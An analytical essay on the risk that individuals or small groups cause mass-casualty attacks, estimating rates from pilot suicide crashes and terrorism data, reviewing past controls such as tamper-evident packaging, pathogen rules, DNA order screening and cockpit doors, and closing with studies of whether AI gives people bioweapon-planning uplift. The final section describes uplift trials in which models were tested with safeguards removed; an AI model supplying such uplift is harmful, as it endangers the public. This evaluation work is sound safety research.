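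If the world had about 200,000 airline pilots on average between 1981 and 2025, they accumulated nine million pilot-years. Four crashes would then be one per 2.25 million pilot-years, and eight would be one per 1.1 million. Sotos's one in a million, which he chose as an example, is close to these rates. The estimate is rough, partly because the number of pilots is a guess and partly because four crashes are so few that they are consistent with any underlying rate between about 0.1 and 1.1 per million pilot-years.

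The comparison has limits. Airlines screen their pilots, doctors examine them regularly, and a second pilot is usually in the cockpit, all of which should lower the figure. But a pilot already has the aircraft and needs only a few minutes, while someone preparing a biological attack would have to stay determined through months of secret work. A pilot who wants to die may also not care about his passengers, which is very different from wanting to kill millions of strangers.

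The most important difference is that a pilot who decides to crash an airliner will probably succeed. For a biological attack, p must include the chance that the attempt works. If one able person in a million tried each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, p would be one in 100 million, and the 3.8 years would become 385. The pilots' rate is therefore probably a rough upper limit for trained specialists.

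### Does training keep dangerous people out?

Multiplying E by one p for everybody assumes that people who can kill on a large scale are as likely to want to as anyone else. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that until now they have been less likely to. He writes that somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill a great many people but usually lacks the discipline to learn how. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the specialist's ability.

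Suppose that 100,000 specialists each have a one-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The median wait for a catastrophe is about 690 years. If a new tool gives the same ability to ten million ordinary people, each ten times as likely as a specialist to use it, the median wait falls to about eight months. If these people were only as dangerous as the specialists, it would be about seven years. In this example, the hundredfold increase in the number of able people shortens the wait more than the tenfold increase in how dangerous each one is.

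Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people who could carry out such an attack may not choose to. A disease might infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it is hard to aim at anyone in particular. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. He thinks this is flimsy protection, because motives change, ideological terrorists such as the September 2001 hijackers do work patiently, and somebody has to want such an attack only once. Still, he would bet against an attack happening immediately after it became widely possible.

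The remark that an attack has to happen only once applies to any risk above zero. The expected wait could be five years or five thousand, depending on the yearly probability, and Amodei gives no figure for that. He makes a stronger point when he observes that crimes requiring little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different kind of person from crimes requiring a lot.

Research on terrorists' education only partly supports him. Gambetta and Hertog's *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009) covers 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education is known, 196 (69 per cent) had at least begun higher education, compared with about 12 per cent of young people in the Arab world of the 1980s. Even if none of the other 120 had begun higher education, the share would still be 48.5 per cent.

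Engineers stood out most among the militants. Of the 178 whose subject Gambetta and Hertog could identify, 78 had studied engineering. Engineers made up about 18 per cent of male students in the countries the researchers could compare, so the odds of being an engineer were three and a half times as high among the militants. Their later book enlarged the sample of militants from Muslim countries to 497. Cherif (2016), a review of the book, gives almost the same shares, with 69 per cent having been to university and 44.9 per cent of those being engineers.

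The reason engineers are overrepresented among militants matters to the model, because if groups recruited them for their skills, organizations would be creating the overlap between ability and motive. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk, Hertog thinks engineers' mindset explains the pattern better than recruitment for technical skills does. The summary adds that engineers in many Muslim countries had worked hard for careers that their economies could not offer. Saudi Arabia was the exception, with only two engineers among the 20 militants whose field of study was known, which would fit this account if Saudi engineers found good jobs more easily. Ideology matters too, because Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers among the left-wing terrorists of Europe, Japan and the Americas, who were also well educated.

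For biological weapons, engineers matter less than people who have studied medicine, pharmacology or science. Of the 178, 23 (13 per cent) had studied these subjects, compared with around 10 per cent of male students in Egypt and Jordan, the two countries for which Gambetta and Hertog give a figure. So there is no sign that studying medicine or science kept people out of these groups, and little sign that it drew them in.

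Amodei's reply to evidence of this kind is that if an attack takes great ability, the attackers who succeed will be able people, even when ability and the wish to kill rarely go together. But Gambetta and Hertog counted members of groups, including many who never carried out a successful attack, so his argument cannot explain all of their result. It may explain part of it, because biographies of leaders and prominent attackers are easier to find.

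Their second sample fits Amodei's argument better. Of 265 Islamist extremists who lived in Western countries, they could find only 33 who had been to university, or 12.5 per cent, far below the share of people in the West who go. Whether ability and the wish to kill go together seems to depend on the place and the movement. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist and its young chemists came from Japanese universities and joined a sect that later turned to murder, so good prospects did not keep everyone out of such groups. Amodei worries most about someone who acts alone, without an organization to supply patience or a plan, and none of these people quite fits that description.

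### People who want an audience and people who want everyone dead

In the 1970s Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that terrorists wanted publicity rather than mass deaths. He thought very large massacres would disgust possible supporters, split the group and bring a harsher response from governments. Jenkins later accepted that some newer groups also wanted many deaths. But even al-Qaeda wanted changes in the world that would be worthless if everyone were dead.

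This lowers p for an attack meant to kill everyone, but it helps less against a disease that spreads further than the attacker intended. A group that wanted to kill a thousand people in one city might start an epidemic that it could not stop. E and p should include such people too, if they are reckless enough.

The philosopher Émile Torres has written about the much smaller number of people who might press a button that ended the world. Torres's examples include believers who expect paradise to follow the apocalypse, people who think ending all life would end suffering, extreme environmentalists who want nature without humans, and people with a personal hatred of everyone. The last type includes some school shooters who wrote before their attacks that they wished they could kill all of humanity.

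Such writings show that some people have this wish, but they are poor evidence of how many do or how many would act on it. If one person in ten million would act on it, that would be about 800 people worldwide, but hardly any of them would have the means.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as a fixed set of people. He thinks totalitarian governments and movements create many of these people, so reducing totalitarianism would lower the risk without more surveillance, which might itself radicalize people. His main illustration is the Chinese novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a young scientist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel suggests how someone might come to hate humanity, but it isn't evidence that this has happened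 often, and Aum's leading members grew up in a peaceful democracy.

People also copy each other, so their decisions are not independent. Amodei points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology caused either change. If biological attacks ever became a fashion in the same way, p could rise quickly for many people at once. A long quiet period would then be a worse guide to the future than the formula suggests, because a second attack might come very soon after the first.

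### Ord's growing pool

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who can use it might grow thousands or millions of times larger, and so might the chance that it includes someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

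His fellow philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that Ord never supports that number. Sceptics already accept most of the facts that Ord lists, such as cheaper gene sequencing, laboratory leaks and the size of the Soviet programme. Ord needs to show that spreading biotechnology will soon give small groups the means to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad says that Ord instead asks what will happen when the circle of people with access widens to include a group like Aum, which is a question and not an argument. He cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any real attack to involve an imperfect strain, crude methods and far fewer deaths than the usual scenarios.

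Thorstad also denies Ord's claim that Aum sought to destroy humanity. This matters because Aum is Ord's best example of a capable group with that aim. A sect that hopes to hasten the end of the world may still expect its own members to survive, in which case a disease that killed everyone would defeat its purpose.

In the model, Ord argues that E is growing, while Thorstad doubts that E is above zero for human extinction. If nobody can cause human extinction, a thousandfold increase in the number of trained people still leaves nobody who can. Thorstad is right that Ord has not shown that anyone can. But that does not make the risk negligible, since the dispute is about what people will be able to do later in the century. One reader of Thorstad's post replied that nobody could have evidence yet about amateur biology in 2085.

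Ord's estimate of one in 30, which Thorstad calls astoundingly high, is low compared with Sotos's figures. Spread evenly over the 80 years to 2100, it comes to about 0.04 per cent a year, roughly one four-hundredth of the 16.5 per cent that Sotos's larger count implies. The estimates don't cover quite the same events, because Sotos includes collapses from which humanity might recover. Ord also includes states and accidents, which should make his figure higher.

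### What forecasters think

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about 170 people to forecast such dangers. Roughly half were subject specialists, and half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with members of their own group, then with a team from the other group, and finally saw what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions that would resolve by 2030, and for some questions also rewarded people for predicting their peers' answers.

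One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people today) within five years. Another was whether a pathogen that had not been engineered would do so. These are the median answers after the discussions.

| More than 1% of humanity killed by | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
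| An engineered pathogen | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Any other pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Any other pathogen | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The experts' figures for engineered pathogens are about five times as high as the superforecasters' for 2030 and 2050, but only two and a half times as high for 2100. The ratio falls because the two groups' medians imply different yearly risks before 2050 and similar ones afterwards. Between 2030 and 2050, the experts' medians imply a risk of about 0.36 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.06 per cent. Between 2050 and 2100, both imply about 0.05 per cent a year. Almost all of their disagreement is therefore about the next few decades. These yearly risks are calculated from differences between medians, which may come from different people, so it is possible that no single forecaster expected this exact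 pattern.

Clancy, an economist who studies science policy, finds that the gap is much wider for worse outcomes. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. He also uses the forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, which he leans towards, faster progress is worth the dangers unless one values the distant future enormously. Under the experts' forecasts, one version of his model implies that it is better not to speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare.

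The question about engineered pathogens also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states, so the answers are upper limits on the risk from individuals and small groups, yet they are far below Sotos's 16.5 per cent. If 180,000 people were able, the experts' yearly risk of 0.36 per cent would mean a p of about one in 50 million, and the superforecasters' 0.06 per cent would mean about one in 300 million. If specialists were instead as dangerous as the four confirmed pilot crashes suggest, the experts' figure would imply that only about 8,000 people were able, and the superforecasters' about 1,400. The forecasts give only the product of p and the number of people able, so they cannot show which of these is nearer the truth.

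A later survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, asked a different panel about a smaller disaster. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at about 0.3 per cent a year. The tournament experts' forecasts implied nearly the same yearly risk, for the decades after 2030, of an epidemic some 800 times deadlier. Either the newer panel was much less worried, or forecasters have trouble adjusting small probabilities to the size of the event. The whole calculation depends on such estimates.

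## What was done after attacks by individuals, and did it work?

Governments usually wrote rules against attacks by individuals just after someone had killed many people in a particular way, and they tried to make that method harder to use. They rarely worked from an estimated probability of attack. In the model, a rule can reduce the number of people able to carry out an attack (E) or lower each one's chance of success, which is part of p. Both effects are hard to measure because attacks of any one kind were rare before and after the rule.

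### Poisoned medicine

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled $100 million worth of the painkiller. Some companies already used protective packaging, but no federal standard required it, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). Within six weeks, the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule requiring packaging that shows a buyer whether anybody has opened it. Congress also made tampering a federal offence, and in 1988 the first person sentenced under that law received two 90-year terms, according to Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result from OTC Drug Product Tampering*.

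Poisonings continued after the Chicago deaths. Time reports that the authorities counted 270 tampering incidents of all kinds in the following month, including pins in Halloween sweets. WTKR's *How an unsolved murder mystery changed our pill bottles* (2018) lists three later cases, two in 1986 and one in 1991, that killed five people in total. In 1989 the FDA began to require two protective features on hard capsules, the form the Chicago poisoner had used. The agency still says no packaging can be completely tamper-proof.

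The main argument for requiring seals on medicine bottles is that a seal protects every buyer without anyone having to identify the poisoner, and a limited number of manufacturers can add it in their factories for very little per bottle. A simple count of deaths before and after 1982 would make the rule look harmful, because murders by poisoned medicine were almost unknown until the Chicago case inspired imitators.

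### Fertilizer and chemical sites

The Oklahoma City bombers of 1995 made their bomb largely from a common farm fertilizer. Congress did not pass a law on its sale until 2007, requiring the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not issued final ones by 2023. Meanwhile, many dealers stopped stocking the fertilizer, and most farmers could switch to others.

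From 2007, a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, regulated sites that stored dangerous chemicals. Sites holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it. The Department of Homeland Security ranked them by risk, and the roughly 3,000 riskiest had to write a security plan, admit inspectors and submit the names of people with access to be checked against the terrorist watch list.

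The programme lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection in the Senate stopped the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer make sites report their chemicals, follow their plans or admit inspectors, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reports that the checks against the watch list stopped too. CISA now offers voluntary help. Members of both parties want the programme back, and one proposed reviving it through the yearly defence bill, reports 3E, a company that sells chemical-safety information. No revival appears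 to have become law by October 2026.

Although the lapse removed the rule overnight and left everything else the same, several quiet years after 2023 are almost no evidence of whether the rule worked, because attacks with chemicals from such sites were already very rare before 2007. The vote is more informative. Nearly every member of the House supported the programme, but it still ended because nothing had happened recently to make its renewal urgent.

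### Explosives precursors in Europe

A 2013 European Union regulation restricted public sales of a short list of chemicals that can be used to make explosives, above a given strength, and required sellers to report suspicious purchases, losses and thefts. The European Commission credited it with reducing the supply of these chemicals, but the attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 still used home-made explosives. A stricter regulation has applied since February 2021. It bars countries from letting people buy the restricted chemicals just by signing a register, extends duties to online marketplaces, and requires sellers to report within 24 hours.

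Some evidence suggests that such rules make bombs less effective. In 2010 a car bomb in New York's Times Square failed to explode, partly because its maker had chosen weaker ingredients, apparently to avoid attracting attention. He was working more or less alone on the bomb, whereas an organization with workshops and years to experiment can adapt. After Northern Ireland restricted fertilizers in 1972, the Irish Republican Army went on making large bombs for more than two decades.

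A report helps only if someone acts on it. The FBI did so in Texas in 2011, when a chemical supplier reported a student. Some months before the July 2011 attack in Oslo and on Utøya, Norwegian customs officers gave their country's security service a list of people who had bought from a foreign chemical firm. The future attacker was on the list, but the security service did not investigate him in time, and the commission that later examined the attack criticized it for this.

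### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post, though he had no good reason to have them. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded the next year, and from 1997 laboratories had to register with the government if they sent or received certain listed organisms, but not if they only kept them.

The anthrax letters of 2001 led to a much broader law. From 2002, anybody who possessed a listed organism had to register, and the FBI had to check the background of each person with access. If the FBI was right about the sender, the 1997 rule could not have stopped him, because he worked with anthrax legitimately at an Army laboratory. The newer checks might have stopped him, but only if somebody had properly reviewed his medical history, which a panel of psychiatrists concluded in 2011 should have disqualified him.

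The government also responded to the letters by spending far more on biological defence. By the end of the decade, well over 10,000 people had approval to work with the listed organisms. If insiders pose the greatest danger, the spending raised the risk while the checks lowered it, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. The rules also slowed useful research. Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that, after the new laws, work on anthrax and Ebola cost two to five times as much per published paper.

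### DNA made to order

Registration controls the organism itself, but companies can now make DNA from a file a customer sends. This is one of the paid laboratory services that worry Kaufman. In *screening*, a company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and fills, delays or refuses the order.

As of early October 2026, no US federal law required every DNA company to screen. The rules, which have changed several times, have instead applied to buyers who receive public money.

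- In 2010 the government published voluntary guidance, which the larger companies turned into an industry standard.
- In April 2024 the White House science office announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy only from companies that screen (OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024)).
- In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left the rules uncertain (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026)).
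- A new policy followed in 2026. It again covers federally funded science, and only Congress can extend it to everyone else, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The new standard takes effect on 13 October 2026. Companies will have to judge a sequence by its resemblance to a listed organism and also by what it does, which is harder to determine. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the government had promised to issue guidance on this before the deadline but had not done so by 2 October.

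Congress could go further. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require the government to act on nucleic acid synthesis screening, and the House has a narrower bill, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In June 2026, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed the letter.

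The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks companies and buyers to screen. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, as part of a wider Biotech Act, but the proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. European companies that screen have therefore mostly done so by choice.

National rules have limited reach, since China has about a third of the world's DNA providers by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the American market could spread the rules abroad without a treaty. If foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers, many would probably screen their orders everywhere. This is plausible for firms that need American customers, but firms that sell mainly at home would have less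 reason to screen.

Nobody yet knows how many attacks screening DNA orders has prevented. It may have prevented none, because no small group is publicly known to have tried to build a pathogen this way. The case for screening is that it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and that it makes an attacker do some of the work, and deal with some of the people, that buying a service would otherwise let them avoid.

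### Guns in Australia

Twelve days after a lone gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's national and state governments agreed on common gun laws. They banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, required every owner to have a licence and a genuine reason, and bought back about 650,000 guns.

Australia had thirteen shootings with at least five victims killed in the eighteen years up to Port Arthur. It had none in the next twenty-two, until a man in Western Australia killed six members of his family in 2018. Simon Chapman and colleagues estimated that if such shootings had continued at the old rate, the chance of so long a gap would have been about one in 200,000. This is strong evidence that the shootings became less frequent, but weaker evidence that the law was the reason. New Zealand kept its semi-automatic rifles legal and also had many years without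 a mass shooting, until the Christchurch attack of 2019. Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996. Chapman's team found that deaths by other means also fell afterwards, so it could not attribute the decline in gun deaths to the law.

The attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025 was Australia's deadliest mass shooting since Port Arthur in 1996. The attackers had obtained their guns legally, although the security services had flagged one of them in 2019, according to JURIST's *Australia passes strict gun control and hate crime legislation*. One attacker held a licence and owned six guns. Australia now has more than four million firearms, more than at the time of Port Arthur, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*. The population has grown by about half since 1996, so the number of guns per person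 may not have risen.

On 20 January 2026 the national parliament passed laws for a new buyback and tighter background checks (Reuters' *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting* (2026)). Licensing authorities are to use the domestic intelligence agency's information about applicants, which addresses the weakness that the 2019 flag exposed. New South Wales, where Bondi is, has limited most people to four guns and farmers to ten (The Tribune's *Australia set to pass tougher gun control laws after Bondi mass shooting*). The buyback depends on the states to pay half the cost and collect the guns, and some of them resisted it (AAP's *'Cheap diversion': gun control overhaul draws fire*). New South Wales was the first to start. It is much too early to measure any effect.

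The Bondi attack does not show that the 1996 law failed. Two men firing into a holiday crowd killed fewer than half as many people as one man had at Port Arthur. The law's ban on faster-firing guns may be part of the reason, though the police response and bystanders' courage also mattered.

### Vehicles and crowds

Almost every adult has a legitimate use for a vehicle, and there is no substitute, so after the 2016 Nice attack governments protected places instead of restricting vehicles. Cities put up bollards and concrete blocks around markets, bridges and pedestrian streets. In 2018 Britain also set up a voluntary scheme in which rental firms train staff to notice suspicious customers.

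Barriers physically stop vehicles, so there is little doubt that they work where they are installed. Complete coverage is difficult because temporary events move around and emergency vehicles need to get in. In the attacks on a Christmas market in Magdeburg in December 2024 and on a New Orleans street twelve days later, both cities had barriers, but the protection was incomplete on the day.

One measure that worked, automatic emergency braking, was meant to prevent ordinary collisions rather than terrorism. The EU had required it on new heavy lorries, and the lorry that a man drove into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 had it. According to German press reports, the brakes stopped the lorry after 70 or 80 metres, whereas the lorry in Nice had travelled well over a kilometre. Unlike a bollard, the brakes go wherever the lorry goes, and road safety alone had justified their cost.

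### Cockpit doors

After hijackers got into the cockpits of four airliners in September 2001, American regulators required airlines to fit reinforced doors by 2003, and other countries followed. The doors can withstand small-arms fire and grenade fragments. According to *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013), each door cost $30,000 to $50,000, and airlines paid $300 to $500 million over ten years.

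The people who wrote the cockpit door rules assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. They considered that a pilot might fall ill, so they gave the crew outside a way to request entry. But a pilot inside could refuse, since otherwise a hijacker could force a crew member to open the door. The *Final Report* (2016) on the Germanwings crash, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, concluded that nobody had fully considered an attack by a pilot, and that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

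On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and within half a minute his co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend. The co-pilot did not let the captain back in or answer repeated calls from air traffic controllers, and the aircraft hit a mountainside about ten minutes after the descent began. Sixteen months earlier, a captain had locked out his co-pilot and crashed an airliner in Namibia, but regulators had not changed the rules.

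The door raised the number of people needed to seize an aircraft from the cabin, but made it easier for one person in the cockpit to destroy it. A weaker door might not have saved those on board. In the crashes of 1982 in Tokyo and 1994 in Morocco, the other pilot was in the cockpit and could not prevent the crash. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 got back into the cockpit and struggled for the controls, but the aircraft still hit the sea.

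A rough calculation suggests that the doors were still worth fitting. The Germanwings and Namibia crashes killed 181 people other than the pilots responsible, or about eight a year over the 23 years since 2003. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000. If the doors lowered the yearly chance of a similar attack by more than about 0.3 percentage points, they have prevented more deaths than they caused, even if all 181 people would have survived with the old doors. No hijackers have since repeated the 2001 attacks, but this may be partly because passengers have become quicker to fight back, as they did against bombers in 2001 and 2009. The doors also do nothing against a bomb in the cabin.

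Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would come in, who could open the door and might make a suicidal pilot hesitate. In July 2016 EASA changed this to let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, and their association said it did not increase security and created other risks (DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*). Australia's regulator also relaxed its rule, because the second person might distract the pilot, touch a switch by accident or be missing from the cabin in an emergency (AirlineRatings' *Australia eases Germanwings two-person cockpit rule*).

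On 18 May 2026, EASA reversed itself again. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores the recommendation, though airlines may still choose another method if they show it is as safe. EASA cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, which require two people in the cockpit, and among European airlines that kept the practice voluntarily. On that evidence, the second person has not created risks greater than the danger of a pilot being locked out. EASA's main concern this time was illness. In 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control.

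The investigators had also considered changes to the door, including fingerprint access for the crew and moving the door back so that pilots would have their own toilet. They recommended none of these changes, because each either weakened protection against hijackers, whom they judged the greater threat, or added cost with little benefit to security. The investigators and a European task force focused more on pilots' health. Doctors had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the Germanwings co-pilot two weeks before the crash, but neither they nor he told the airline or the authorities. He probably feared losing his licence. European airlines now have to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and give them access to support from fellow pilots. Such support depends on pilots coming forward, and the co-pilot never used the programmes that already existed.

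Regulators have kept strengthening protection against hijackers. The FAA (2023), the American aviation regulator, required new airliners to have a second, lighter barrier to protect the cockpit when its door is open. Airways reports that the requirement took effect in August 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks that prompted it, and does not cover older aircraft. The pilots' union expects American airlines to receive more than 150 aircraft with barriers by the end of the year, which would be about 2.5 per cent of the roughly 6,000 that Stewart and Mueller counted.

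Stewart and Mueller calculated how likely an attack would have to be for each measure to pay for itself, which happens when p × L × R equals the measure's yearly cost. Here p is the yearly chance of an otherwise successful attack, L is the loss from one, and R is the share of that risk the measure removes. Fitting barriers to every American airliner would cost $13.5 million a year and break even at a p of 0.5 per cent, or one attack in 200 years. This implies that the barriers would save an expected $2.7 billion for each otherwise successful attack. Armed air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would break even only with more than two such attacks every year. Stewart and Mueller assume that the layers of security work independently and admit this may not hold, but the gap between the two measures is too wide for that to change which is more cost-effective.

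### Why some controls work better than others

Controls have been cheapest to run where only a few companies supply the product. The FDA could protect millions of people by regulating medicine manufacturers, and the companies that sell synthetic DNA are still few enough for a similar approach. A rule on fertilizer has to reach thousands of rural dealers, and no rule could reach everybody who sells a car.

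Honest users also need a substitute for whatever is restricted. Most Australian farmers could manage with slower-firing guns, and most hobbyists can buy weaker versions of the chemicals that the EU restricts. Researchers who study anthrax cannot use something harmless instead, so the laws on pathogens burden them far more. Honest people lobby against rules that burden them heavily, as happened with fertilizer in the United States.

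Unlike bans, suspicious-purchase reports rely on sellers to notice a possible plot. They catch people whom no licensing rule would have refused. They also restore some of the risk of detection that a lone actor avoids by having no accomplices, but only if the police have time to follow up the reports.

### Do attackers simply change weapons?

A control may save nobody if attackers switch to another method. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking became more common. Embassies with stronger security suffered fewer attacks, but attackers killed more diplomats elsewhere.

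The evidence from ordinary crime is more hopeful. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in about 26 per cent of the comparisons. In about 27 per cent, the measure also reduced crime in places or of types it did not target, perhaps because criminals did not know exactly where the protection ended. These were mostly thieves and vandals, however, and someone who has planned a massacre for a year may be more persistent.

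Even if every attacker switches weapons, a control can save lives if the substitute is less deadly. Suppose a control stops ten bombings that would have killed 30 people each, and all ten attackers use knives instead and kill three each. The toll falls from 300 to 30. But the substitute can also be deadlier. The attacks with the most deaths per attacker used fire or aircraft, and matches can't be licensed. An arsonist killed 15 people in a hostel in Childers, Australia, in 2000, four years after the gun law. But an arson attack on a Brisbane nightclub had also killed 15 in 1973, so the Childers fire is weak evidence that the law pushed killers towards fire.

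Attackers who are blocked from one method may switch to another, but this matters less for attacks with the largest death tolls. There are dozens of ways to kill ten people, but very few that might let a small group kill a million. Someone who could not get a dangerous pathogen would have no easy substitute, so controls on rare methods should work better than controls on common ones, if they cover most suppliers.

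### Waiting for the first disaster

Most of these rules came after people had died, and the delay varied enormously.

| Trigger | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol poisonings, September 1982 | Packaging standard | About 5 weeks |
| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | Law on fertilizer sales, without final rules by 2023 | Over 12 years |
| Port Arthur, April 1996 | National agreement on guns | 12 days |
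| Hijackings, September 2001 | Deadline for reinforced doors | 19 months |
| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | Law on possessing pathogens | About 8 months |
| Germanwings, March 2015 | Two-person recommendation, not binding | 3 days |
| Bondi Beach, December 2025 | National gun laws | About 5 weeks |
| No attack | Voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders, 2010 | No general legal duty after 16 years |

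Learning from a first attack is tolerable when that attack kills seven people, or even a few hundred, but it would be a terrible way to control a weapon that could kill millions the first time. DNA screening is the clearest case here of a control that people designed before any disaster, and governments have been slower to make it compulsory than any of the other controls.

Governments have occasionally acted without waiting for a disaster. The man who ordered plague bacteria in 1995 hurt nobody, but Congress passed a law in response within about a year. It acted because a supplier's employee became suspicious and reported him, and because newspapers then explained how little had stood in his way.

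## Does AI give unskilled people expert ability?

Laws on dangerous microbes and DNA orders try to keep materials away from people who might misuse them. No law restricts who can acquire the skill to use those materials, and so far people have lacked it largely because it is hard to learn. If an AI system could supply the skill, a biological attack might require fewer people, and far more people might be capable of carrying one out.

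Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. In the cheapest studies, both groups answer questions. In others, they write a plan for specialists to grade. In the most expensive, they do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of the real task. AI has helped a great deal in some of these studies and hardly at all in others.

### Plans on paper

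In a 2024 RAND study, fifteen small teams role-played attackers planning a biological attack. Some had a chatbot and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, reports no significant difference between the plans. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). Fifteen teams are too few to detect a moderate effect, and participants lost time to the chatbots' refusals. The chatbots were also several generations older than today's.

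Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group used basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the internet group, and people with Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level at which its policy required stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards, according to a summary of the *System card*.

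A ratio like 2.53 is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison group's score. Going from 2 to 5 per cent and going from 36 to 90 per cent both multiply the score by 2.5, but only a score of 90 per cent means a nearly complete plan.

### Questions that experts get wrong

SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment or how to fix it, which is closer to practical skill than ordinary exam questions. About three dozen leading virologists each answered part of the test and averaged 22 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of them on questions in their own specialities. The newest models score between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

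The experts' score of 22 per cent is better than it sounds, because each question lists several statements and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. An expert who was 75 per cent sure about each of five statements would get the whole question right 24 per cent of the time (0.75^5).

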